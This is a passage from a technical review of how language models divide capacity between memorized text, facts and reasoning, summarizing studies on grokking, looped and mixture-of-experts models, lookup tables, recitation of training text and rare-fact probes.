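Barron and White's smallest model did not learn arithmetic in general, although they argue that a model too small to store every example has to find a rule. On problems involving numbers from 10 to 19, it got none of the additions and about 5% of the subtractions right. It also failed the four withheld problems when trained on arithmetic and capitals together, as did every other model.

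Four problems are a very small test, and the researchers reported each model's best result during training, using a score that included those problems. This could favour a model that solved them only some of the time. The largest model also had a learning rate a thousandth of the others'. That difference can't explain why the two middle models failed, since they had the same settings as the smallest. The second smallest got a couple of the withheld additions right early in training but later got them wrong.

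*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in larger and more realistic models. The researchers took partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models and added sentences about eight invented entities to their training text. The entities belonged to a hidden family tree, in which close relatives shared more properties. One entity, "bisder", also had a property that the training text never included for its closest relative, "ruper". The researchers measured how much more likely a model was to assign ruper this property than a property of a more distant relative.

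Models of every size that Sobotka and colleagues describe in detail generalized along the tree, but the effect was weaker in larger models. It declined between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia, most clearly at the two ends of the range, and between 1 and 7 billion in OLMo 2. The larger Pythia models memorized the stated facts faster but generalized more slowly. The researchers suggest that a model that can store each fact quickly has less need to represent what the entities have in common.

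The study did not test that explanation directly. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, and that rate may have varied with model size. Other results from the study complicate the idea that more capable models generalize less. For example, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model generalized more strongly when it had trained longer on ordinary text before it saw the invented facts.

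### A race between memorizing and generalizing

Both patterns could occur if larger models learn rules faster but memorize even faster. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger language models memorize faster, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* later measured both speeds in small transformers.

The main task was division modulo a prime number *p*, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to *p* − 1. Models trained on half of the possible problems. Generalization time was the number of passes over the data before a model got 99% of the other half right. Memorization time was how long separate models of the same size took to learn random labels containing as much information as the answers.

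Very small models learned neither the training problems nor the held-out ones. Somewhat larger models generalized without memorizing first, even when they had enough capacity to store every answer. Beyond a certain size, models memorized first and generalized later, a pattern called grokking. Across ten primes, the size at which grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the memorization and generalization times crossed. Grokking typically began at a size about 32% below this crossing point, so the crossing point needs calibration before it can predict an exact size.

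The measured times followed two approximate formulas:

$$T_{\text{gen}} = 8.02\times10^{8}\;p^{-0.452}\,N^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = 2.94\,e^{15.5 r}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *r* is again the data-to-capacity ratio. The constants for memorization differ from those given earlier because they come from a separate fit. Both times fall as models grow. With *p* = 113, the formulas give:

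| Parameters | Passes to memorize | Passes to generalize | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 212 | 124 | Generalizing |
| 500,000 | 16 | 45 | Memorizing |
| 10 million | 3.2 | 1.6 | Generalizing |

Memorization speeds up greatly between the first two sizes. After that, it can hardly get faster because the formula never drops below 2.94 passes, but generalization keeps speeding up, so the order reverses again in the largest model. This second reversal is less certain than the first because the last row extrapolates from formulas that fit the data only approximately.

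More data narrows the range of model sizes in which memorization comes first. The formulas imply that this range disappears once *p* exceeds about 168. In practice, some sizes still grokked consistently at *p* = 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

A model that groks memorizes its training examples first but still learns the rule later, and in these experiments larger models learned it in fewer passes than smaller ones. A test that stopped after the larger model had memorized the examples but before it had learned the rule would find only memorization. Barron and White checked for this by training their largest model for 1.5 million steps, and it still solved none of the withheld problems. However, they used an even lower learning rate for that run, so it may not have been long enough to settle the question.

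### The amount of data

The experiments that favoured small models used very little data. Barron and White trained on 196 arithmetic problems and Sobotka and colleagues on eight entities, while Huang and colleagues used 5,000 pairs for each task. With few examples, learning a rule saves little effort over memorising them, and a larger model can memorise them quickly.

Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, tested the effect of data by varying the number of training examples while keeping the model the same. Their models learned to fill in a grid of scores for aligning two short sequences of letters, as biologists do with DNA. They added four random binary digits to each answer, which a model could only memorize. With few examples, the model learned the grids and the random digits at about the same pace and did badly on new sequences. With many, it learned the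 grids first, even though they were much longer than the digits, and did well on new sequences.

The amount of data influenced whether the models learned the rule or the random digits first, but more data did not always make the rule quicker to learn. Beyond a certain number of examples, the same models needed more training steps to reach a given accuracy on new sequences. Models learning three-digit multiplication did not slow down in this way.

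Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may need more exposure before they generalize along the tree. They held the data fixed while changing the model, so their result could reflect either a lasting weakness of large models or too little data for their size.

### Repetition and the length of training

Frequent repetition removes one of the large models' advantages. Huang and colleagues argue that small models fail because they forget a rare task between examples. Models had almost no chance to forget in the taxonomy experiment, which presented the invented facts in every batch for 5,000 steps, or in the arithmetic experiment, where each batch covered about half of the data. When Sobotka and colleagues presented the facts less often, their models failed to memorize even the stated ones, so the researchers could not measure generalization.

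Long training on the same data can also make a large model worse after it has generalized. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on networks of facts and tested them on other facts that followed from these. For instance, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. After prolonged training, medium-sized models did best and larger ones had overfitted. But larger models could match the medium-sized ones when the researchers compared each model at its best point in training, so stopping earlier would have removed the apparent disadvantage of size.

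*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found the same sequence in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger models predicted test answers better early in training, then deteriorated faster. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) followed three tiny transformers for a million steps. The largest increasingly favoured strings it had seen and became much worse at predicting new combinations.

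Repetition alone is not enough to cause this. At the highest frequency in Huang and colleagues' experiments, each training pair would appear about 10,000 times in a full run, and the larger models still learned modular addition. Those models were also trained on billions of tokens of other text, and on far more distinct examples of the task than the models in the arithmetic experiment.

### The kind of task

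Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of generalization. In modular addition, the training pairs imply a correct answer for every withheld pair. In the taxonomy experiment, nothing in the text implies that ruper has bisder's extra property. Guessing that it does is reasonable because close relatives share many properties, but the text states those shared properties for both entities in every batch and never states the extra one for ruper. A model that learns this distinction will give ruper a low probability of having the property. Larger models may therefore generalize less along the tree because they learned the facts more precisely, so the result doesn't show that they are worse at learning rules.

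The difficulty of the rule also matters. *TRAP* (2026) tested three model sizes on tasks whose rules varied in difficulty. All three learned the learnable rules and memorized the unlearnable examples, and size mostly affected how fast they did so. For harder rules, a small model may lack the capacity to generalize at all. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), a four-layer model of width 256 could memorize incorrect training answers perfectly on one task, but a model of the same size could not reach perfect accuracy on new problems that required two steps of reasoning, so those needed a larger model.

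Differences in data, repetition and task can explain most of the conflict, but no experiment has yet varied them together with model size. The arithmetic result is the hardest to explain this way, because the two smallest models trained on the same data with the same settings, and only the smaller one solved the withheld problems. A direct test would repeat that experiment using arithmetic on larger numbers, many more withheld problems and several random starting points, to see whether the smaller model's advantage disappears as the number of training examples grows.

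## What happens when storage and computation are added separately

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every parameter outside the embedding is used to process every token, so a model with ten times the parameters does about ten times as much computation per token. When it learns something a smaller model could not, the reason may be the extra storage, the extra computation or both. To separate the two, some researchers have built models that reuse the same layers, which adds computation without adding parameters. Others have built models that use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total can grow with little extra computation.

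### The best model size for each skill

Even with ordinary models, researchers can study whether a skill benefits more from parameters or from data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a model with 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, while a model with 200 million can train on only 5 billion. At a fixed budget, the plot of loss against model size is roughly U-shaped, and its lowest point marks the best size.

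Researchers usually find this point using the loss on general text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found it separately for knowledge questions and for code, using the loss on the correct answers. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. The best models for knowledge questions were larger than those for general text, especially at small budgets, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more data. The pattern also held on test sets that the researchers set aside until they had formed the hypothesis.

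The training mix explains part of the difference. The standard mix was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. When Roberts and colleagues raised the proportion of code from about 11% to more than 80%, the best model size for code increased. More knowledge data also increased the best size for knowledge questions. When each skill had the same proportion of relevant data, the best size was still larger for knowledge questions than for code. The two sizes matched only when the mix had about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge data. Roberts and colleagues suggest that knowledge is harder to compress. But they tested different mixes only at the smallest budget, and they used code to stand in for all reasoning.

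The choice of validation text also changed the estimated best size. At the smallest budget, the difference was more than 30% with the standard mix and almost 50% with some others. It was still above 10% at the three largest budgets.

A larger best size for knowledge means that, at that budget, adding parameters improves performance on knowledge questions more than training on the tokens given up for them would. It does not mean that knowledge takes up more of the model. The larger models also do more computation per token, so these experiments can't show whether the benefit comes from storage.

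### Using the same layers more than once

A looped language model passes each token's vector through the same layers several times. Four passes take about four times as much computation as one but use the same parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test storage and computation separately.

For storage, they used synthetic biographies, as Allen-Zhu and Li had. They trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, with 1,000 exposures to each. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they used their layers once or four times, so quadrupling the computation did not noticeably increase the number of facts they could hold.

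It made a large difference on a task that required many steps. The models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 and give the answer immediately, without writing down intermediate results. Zhu and colleagues trained separate models for three maximum lengths and tested each on expressions of the maximum length:

| Layers and passes | Accuracy with 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
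|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The last four models do roughly the same amount of computation, so computation alone can't explain why the 12-layer model did much worse on the longest expressions than two models with far fewer parameters. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reusing layers makes a repeated procedure easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to learn it separately at each depth. The advantage may be smaller for tasks that don't repeat the same operation.

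Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that combined three facts, such as naming the teacher of someone's instructor's instructor. These questions require both stored facts and computation, so a model can get better at using its knowledge without storing more. For example, the 1.4-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues released scored 41% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, after one pass and 67% after four. Some of this gain may have occurred because training prepared the model to use up to four passes.

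Looping does not fully replace separate layers. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, kept the computation per token nearly constant and replaced some of a model's layers with repeated ones. They fitted the standard scaling law with an effective number of parameters in place of the actual one:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}$$

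$N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of parameters in the repeated layers, *r* is the number of passes, and $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of other parameters, excluding the embedding. If φ were 1, repeating layers would work as well as adding new ones, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes through a block were equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

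Schwethelm and colleagues also fitted φ to individual kinds of task, and the results complicate a simple division between knowledge and reasoning. For knowledge questions, φ was higher than 0.46 but below 1, whereas it should be near zero if recall depended only on the number of stored parameters. Maths problems and simple reasoning tasks showed no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models, possibly because the models were too small or trained too briefly.

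The two studies' findings about knowledge can both be right. Zhu and colleagues measured how much a model could store after 1,000 exposures to every fact. Ordinary web text repeats most facts far less often, so a model may have unused capacity but still have trouble learning or retrieving them. Extra passes could help with learning or retrieval without raising the storage limit.

### Adding parameters that most tokens skip

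A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with several MLPs, called experts. A small router sends each token to a few of them. The model's total parameters include every expert, but its active parameters include only the experts that process a given token. Adding experts therefore increases storage but barely changes the computation per token.

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) compared memory and reasoning in mixture-of-experts models. To test memory, they trained models on invented phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries and recorded the largest that each could recall with at least 90% accuracy. That size increased with total parameters, and a model with 42 million active parameters did better than an ordinary (dense) model with ten times as many. To test reasoning, they had the models find the shortest path between two points in a new 50-point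 graph. Accuracy increased with active parameters, but adding experts helped little.

The difference has a theoretical basis. If the router divides *n* phone numbers evenly among *K* experts, each expert needs to store only *n*/*K*. A graph problem, however, may require information about many connections at once. In a one-layer model, attention has to put that information into the current token's vector before any expert receives it. Jelassi and colleagues proved for a simple path problem that if the vector is too narrow, no number of experts can recover what is missing. But their experiments changed active parameters by changing the width, so the path results could reflect a need for more dimensions as much as for more computation.

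They found a similar pattern after training on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. Scores on knowledge questions followed total parameters, but mixture-of-experts models did worse on commonsense and maths than dense models with the same total. When the models had the same loss on held-out text, mixture-of-experts models did about as well as dense ones on reasoning and better on knowledge.

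Measurements of stored bits also support the link between factual knowledge and total parameters. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times fewer bits per parameter than a dense model, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. It therefore stored nearly nine times as many bits per active parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall among 41 released mixture-of-experts models, while active parameters explained 41%.

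### When more experts make reasoning worse

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that adding experts can reduce reasoning scores. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, training loss fell and scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, kept rising. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose and then fell.

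GSM8K scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this dataset. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that with more experts, each one receives too little data to learn to reason well. Roberts and colleagues found a similar preference for data in code. At the same number of tokens per parameter, models that used more computation by sending each token to more experts did better on maths.

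The decline remained after reinforcement learning on maths problems, and also when the models generated 128 answers to each problem and chose the most common one. Programming tests showed a similar pattern. Every model in the main experiment trained on the same amount of text, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger dataset might allow more experts before reasoning suffers.

Other comparisons change parameters and data together. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) compares a looped model with 1.3 billion total parameters to an unlooped one with 2.9 billion, trained with equal compute. With four passes, the smaller model nearly matched the larger one on GSM8K, at 41.5% against 42.9%, and did slightly better on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On TriviaQA, it scored 27.1% against 39.8%. This gap is consistent with a shortage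 of storage, but the looped model also trained on about 3 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion, so it saw each fact less often.

The benefit for knowledge may extend beyond recalling facts. *MobileMoE* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models had the greatest advantage over dense models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on knowledge questions and reading comprehension. But the models compared came from several developers and differed in training as well as design.

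### A separate table for common phrases

Experts still have to compute their outputs, but a lookup table returns stored vectors directly, so enlarging it adds almost no computation. Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested such a table, called Engram, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026).

Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens into positions in the table. The same phrase always leads to the same entries, whatever came before it. But a phrase can have several meanings, and different phrases sometimes share an entry, so a gate compares the retrieved vector with the current token's vector and reduces the retrieved vector's effect if it doesn't suit the context.

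Cheng and colleagues looked for the best split between experts and the table while keeping both total and active parameters fixed. They divided only the inactive parameters, those that a given token does not use. In models with 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion total parameters, loss was lowest when the table received about 20–25% of these inactive parameters. In the larger model, the table reduced loss from 1.725 to 1.711. Giving it about 60% produced roughly the same loss as using experts alone.

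About 90% of the parameters in these models were inactive, so the best table took up roughly 18–23% of the whole model. This share was similar at both sizes, so the best table size grew roughly in proportion to the model. But the larger model had less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one, and both had the same ratio of total to active parameters. A trend over a wider range of sizes could easily have gone unnoticed.

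Cheng and colleagues then trained two models, each with 26.7 billion total parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. One used only experts, and the other replaced 17 of the 72 routed experts in each layer with a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
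| MMLU (exams) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

Although the table was a form of storage, it improved factual recall less than reasoning. One reason is that the table replaced experts that could also hold facts, so total storage did not change. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table also reduced the work of the early layers. In an example they take from earlier research, a language model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented Wales as a country in its first layers and identified Diana only at the sixth. A table can supply information about such a phrase much sooner.

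Comparisons of the two models' internal vectors support this explanation. The fifth layer of the model with a table most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without one. The model with a table was also better at finding several pieces of information in a long document, with 97% accuracy compared with 84% for the other model. It was still better when the researchers used an earlier version of it whose loss matched the other model's. They suggest that attention was needed less for nearby words and could be used more for distant ones.

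Switching the table off after training reduced scores on factual tests to 29–44% of their original level, while scores on reading tests stayed at 81–93%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table was the main store of factual knowledge. But they acknowledge that the model had never trained without the table, a common weakness of ablation. If the table helps the model recognise names, removing it could also stop the model from retrieving facts stored in the experts. The small gains on TriviaQA and PopQA show that a model without a table can store most of the same facts elsewhere.

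The best split probably also depends on the table's design. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) found that adding more independent lookups to Engram helped only modestly, while a version that shared information between phrases of different lengths improved more consistently as it grew. With a better table, the best split might give the table a larger share of the parameters.

### Why a designed split is different from a learned one

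Looping added computation without adding storage, and experts added storage with little extra computation, so together they give strong evidence that arbitrary facts need stored parameters. The evidence doesn't link reasoning as clearly to one resource. Depending on the task, reasoning improved with more passes, more active experts, more data per parameter or a table of phrases. Some of these changes affect how easily a model learns a procedure, or how much computation is available to carry it out, rather than how much storage the procedure needs.

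Even for facts, these experiments measure the benefit of adding a resource, not how much of it each function already uses. Suppose grammar uses 300 of a model's 1,000 units of storage and would gain nothing from more, while facts use 100 and would benefit from another 100. Adding storage would improve the model's recall of facts but not its grammar, even though grammar uses three times as much storage.

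Separating storage from computation by design also changes what the rest of the model does. Engram's early layers seem to have taken on different functions once the table handled common phrases. The best size for the table therefore does not measure how many parameters a model without a table would use for those phrases. Such a model might spread the same information across several layers, in weights that also serve other functions.

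A standard transformer does not have separate parameters for storage and computation. The same MLP weight can help retrieve a fact on one token and carry out a step of arithmetic on another. When developers enlarge the model, they add capacity for storage and computation together, and training can use the same new weights for both.

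## Memorized text, facts and reasoning in trained models of different sizes

Researchers have to infer how an ordinary trained model uses its weights by observing what it can do, or what it can no longer do after they remove part of it. Many have measured recitation, in which a model continues a passage from its training data word for word.

### Reciting training text

The usual test for memorization gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 tokens exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They took the passages from the models' training data, the Pile, and deliberately included many that appear in it more than once. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the fraction of passages the models reproduced by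 19 percentage points.

Larger GPT-Neo models completed more passages because they had memorized more, not because they predict text better. Carlini and colleagues checked this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones.

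Prompt length also affects how much memorized text a model reproduces. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, so a test with short prompts misses some of what a model has memorized.

Averages over many passages can hide large differences between works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They calculated the probability that a model, prompted with 50 tokens from a book, would produce the next 50, and counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. In books published after the models were trained, nothing came close to this threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

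Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It could generate a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from the first few words. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (*Memorization*, 2025) similarly reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, also using the Llama 3 70B family. They could extract more from popular books, which probably appear more often in the training data.

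Size explains only some of these differences. With the threshold raised to 1%, Cooper and colleagues could extract 91% of the Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B but only 25% from Llama 1 65B. The models are almost the same size, so most of the gap must come from how Meta trained them. Larger models usually memorize more, but at a threshold of 50%, Cooper and colleagues extracted less of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, from Llama 3.1 70B (0.12%) than from Pythia 12B (0.26%).

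### Why more recited text does not mean a larger memorized share

Recitation grows much more slowly than the number of parameters, so its growth alone doesn't imply that it takes up a growing share of the model. If the GPT-Neo trend continued, a model with 13 billion parameters would recite about 59% of the sample, compared with 40% at 1.3 billion. That is about one and a half times as many passages for ten times the parameters, or about a seventh as many per parameter. The sample contained unusually many repeated passages, so recitation over the whole training set could grow at a different rate.

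The all-or-nothing test can also exaggerate small changes. Suppose a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 85%. The probability of the whole passage is then 0.03%, too low to count as extracted in Cooper and colleagues' test. If a larger model gives each token 88%, the passage's probability is 0.17%, and it counts. Encoding the passage with the larger model takes only 2.5 fewer bits, but the number of extracted tokens rises from 0 to 50.

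A complete book takes up very little of a large model's capacity. By Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can hold about 252 billion bits. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so at one bit of information per character, a rough estimate for English, it would take up about a millionth of that capacity. If books in Books3 average 500,000 characters, 0.6% of the collection would take up about a quarter of 1%. This figure excludes text the model recites from other sources.

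### Separating functions by the curvature of the loss

A more direct approach is to find the weights that recitation depends on and remove them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted directions in a model's weights by curvature, meaning how sharply the loss changes as the weights move along each direction.

A small change to the weights in certain directions can ruin a model's recall of a memorized passage, so the loss for that passage curves sharply in those directions. Different passages depend on different directions, so the curvature in each of these directions is low when averaged over many texts. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average is 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1. Sorting by average curvature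 therefore separates directions that many texts share from those that matter for only a few.

Calculating every curvature exactly would be impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. For each MLP weight matrix *W*, they recorded the input vectors and the gradients at the output over about 20 million tokens. They then found the main directions of variation in each, $v_j$ for the inputs and $u_i$ for the gradients, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. The matrix can be written as

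$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{T}, \qquad \text{curvature of each term} \approx \lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the amount of each term in *W*. To edit the model, they kept the terms with the highest curvature and set the rest to zero.

In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text. The sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. The researchers then removed the flatter terms from two of the three MLP matrices in each of three late layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The effect varied greatly by task:

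| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and maths | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The edit harmed recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy at naming company chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact barely changed. In one school maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edited model's score on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76% to 81%.

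The damage to arithmetic makes it harder to separate memory from reasoning. A model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that few texts need, and either would depend on flat directions. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right, so flatness is better evidence that a direction is rarely used than that it stores a memory.

Only the recitation test was repeated on a second model, OLMo-2 1B. The edit reduced exact recitation of training passages to about 3% in both models. On a separate set of historical quotations, recitation after the edit was 28% in the 1B model and 16% in the 7B model. But the edit also damaged general prediction more in the 7B model, so it may not have been equally strong in both. The method separates functions, but without tests of facts and reasoning at both sizes, the results don't show that the balance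 between functions shifts with model size.

The 23% figure also doesn't measure a share of capacity, because the flattest half contains half the directions in any model by definition. To test whether shares change with model size, researchers would have to remove directions gradually from models of several sizes and record what fraction they could remove before each function failed.

### Where recitation happens in larger and smaller models

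*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) tested which layers recitation depends on by bypassing attention in one layer at a time, so that each token in that layer received information only from itself. It covered Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and two GPT-Neo models. Bypassing a late layer often reduced recitation a lot while barely changing benchmark scores. Bypassing an early layer also stopped recitation, but it made the models incoherent.

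The late-layer effect was weaker in larger models. They may spread recitation over more layers, or have other components that can compensate for a missing one. The choice of passages could also contribute. Menta and colleagues used passages that models of every size had memorized, and a passage that a 1.4-billion-parameter model can recite may be especially well memorized by a 12-billion-parameter model. If so, the larger model would resist the same damage even if it organized recitation the same way.

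Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, investigated where in the network models learn to recite text. In six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they estimated how training on a passage, training on other text and weight decay each changed the model's loss on that passage. They then assigned each effect to particular layers. Much of the learning took place in the lower layers, and more of it in MLPs than in attention.

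These results can both be right, because a passage may leave its main trace in the lower layers and still need attention in the late ones to produce the right words. Menta and colleagues couldn't test early attention separately, because bypassing it broke everything else. When Eichin and colleagues set a tiny fraction of the most influential weights to zero, recitation stopped with little damage to other predictions. Many of those weights were in attention, even though more of the learning had appeared in the MLPs. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop recitation. That head could be part of a shared mechanism for retrieving passages, so its small size doesn't show how much room the passages take up.

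The same study suggests that larger models may recite more because they forget less of what they learn. Training on other text tended to erase frequently repeated passages from the lower layers, so the models needed repeated training on them. This forgetting was weaker in larger models, and in the largest, weight decay even improved recitation slightly on average. Huang and colleagues similarly found that small models forgot rare tasks between examples. A larger model could therefore recite more without using a larger share of its weights for recitation.

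Eichin and colleagues did not find that larger models memorize faster, which contradicts *Memorization Without Overfitting*. But they studied only 32 passages of each kind, and they simulated the training updates because Pythia's developers had not released all the information needed to reproduce them.

### Facts and reasoning within model series

Models can remember facts as well as exact text, and most facts appear in many different wordings. To compare factual knowledge with reasoning, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, asked 15 models to answer the same exam questions both immediately and after writing out their reasoning. They treated accuracy on the immediate answers as a measure of knowledge and the improvement after reasoning as a measure of reasoning.

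The results on the MMLU exams included these two series:

| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Change in points | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 50.0% | −3.9 | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 71.8% | 4.0 | 36.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 81.1% | 1.5 | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama 1B | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.1 | 29.4% | 52.6% |
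| Llama 8B | 60.3% | 65.7% | 5.4 | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 70B | 81.1% | 82.4% | 1.3 | 38.1% | 7.2% |

Immediate answers improved by 26 points in the Qwen series and 46 in the Llama series. The benefit of reasoning grew from the smallest models to the medium-sized ones, then shrank in the larger ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that increasing model size improves knowledge more than reasoning.

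That conclusion depends on measuring reasoning by the number of points it adds. Reasoning can correct only the answers a model first gets wrong, which are 19% for Llama 70B and 40% for Llama 8B. Suppose Llama 70B started with the 8B model's immediate answers but kept its own rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones. It would correct about 15% of all answers and spoil 4%, for a gain of about 11 points, twice the 8B model's gain. This calculation doesn't measure the larger model's reasoning, because the rates might change with a different set of errors, but it shows that the gain can shrink even when reasoning improves.

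Most of the improvement with size came because reasoning changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, while the proportion of wrong answers it corrected changed much less. The gain also depended on training. QwQ 32B, a Qwen model trained specifically to reason, gained 7.9 points, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

The benefit also varied by subject. Across the 15 models, reasoning raised scores by an average of 19 points in mathematics and lowered them by 3 in political science. A model can also do some arithmetic inside its layers without writing anything down, so immediate answers don't measure recall alone. The two scores are useful for comparing performance, but neither can be converted into an amount of capacity.

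### Estimating a model's size from rare facts

Rare facts test memory more directly, since a model can't deduce the founding year of an obscure museum. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* used about 1,300 such questions, in seven tiers of increasing obscurity, to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. The estimates are rough, with a 90% range from about one third to three times the estimated size. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

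The steady rise of 16 points partly reflects how the test was built. Questions were sorted into tiers by the first of six increasingly capable models to answer them correctly. The five models with known sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters, in fairly even steps on a logarithmic scale. Each tier counts equally towards the score, although there are far more obscure facts than famous ones. If each tier stood for ten times as many facts as the one before, a model that mastered one more tier would know about ten times as much but gain only a seventh of the total score. The number of facts a model knows could therefore grow in proportion to its number of parameters while its score grew only with the logarithm of that number.

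The study describes a model's parameters as the sum of three parts, for facts, procedures and language:

$$N = N_{\text{fact}} + N_{\text{proc}} + N_{\text{ling}}$$

This division is an assumption, and the study didn't measure any of the three parts.

Newer models can match the reasoning scores of older ones with far fewer parameters. By one estimate, the number needed halves about every three and a half months. If scores on a test of rare facts had followed the same trend, models of a given size would have gained about 1.3 points a month. They actually gained 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). Better training may have freed some of the parameters that reasoning used to need, but there is little sign that models use them to store rare facts. However, newer models may refuse more questions when they are unsure, which lowers their scores on this test.

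### Making a model smaller

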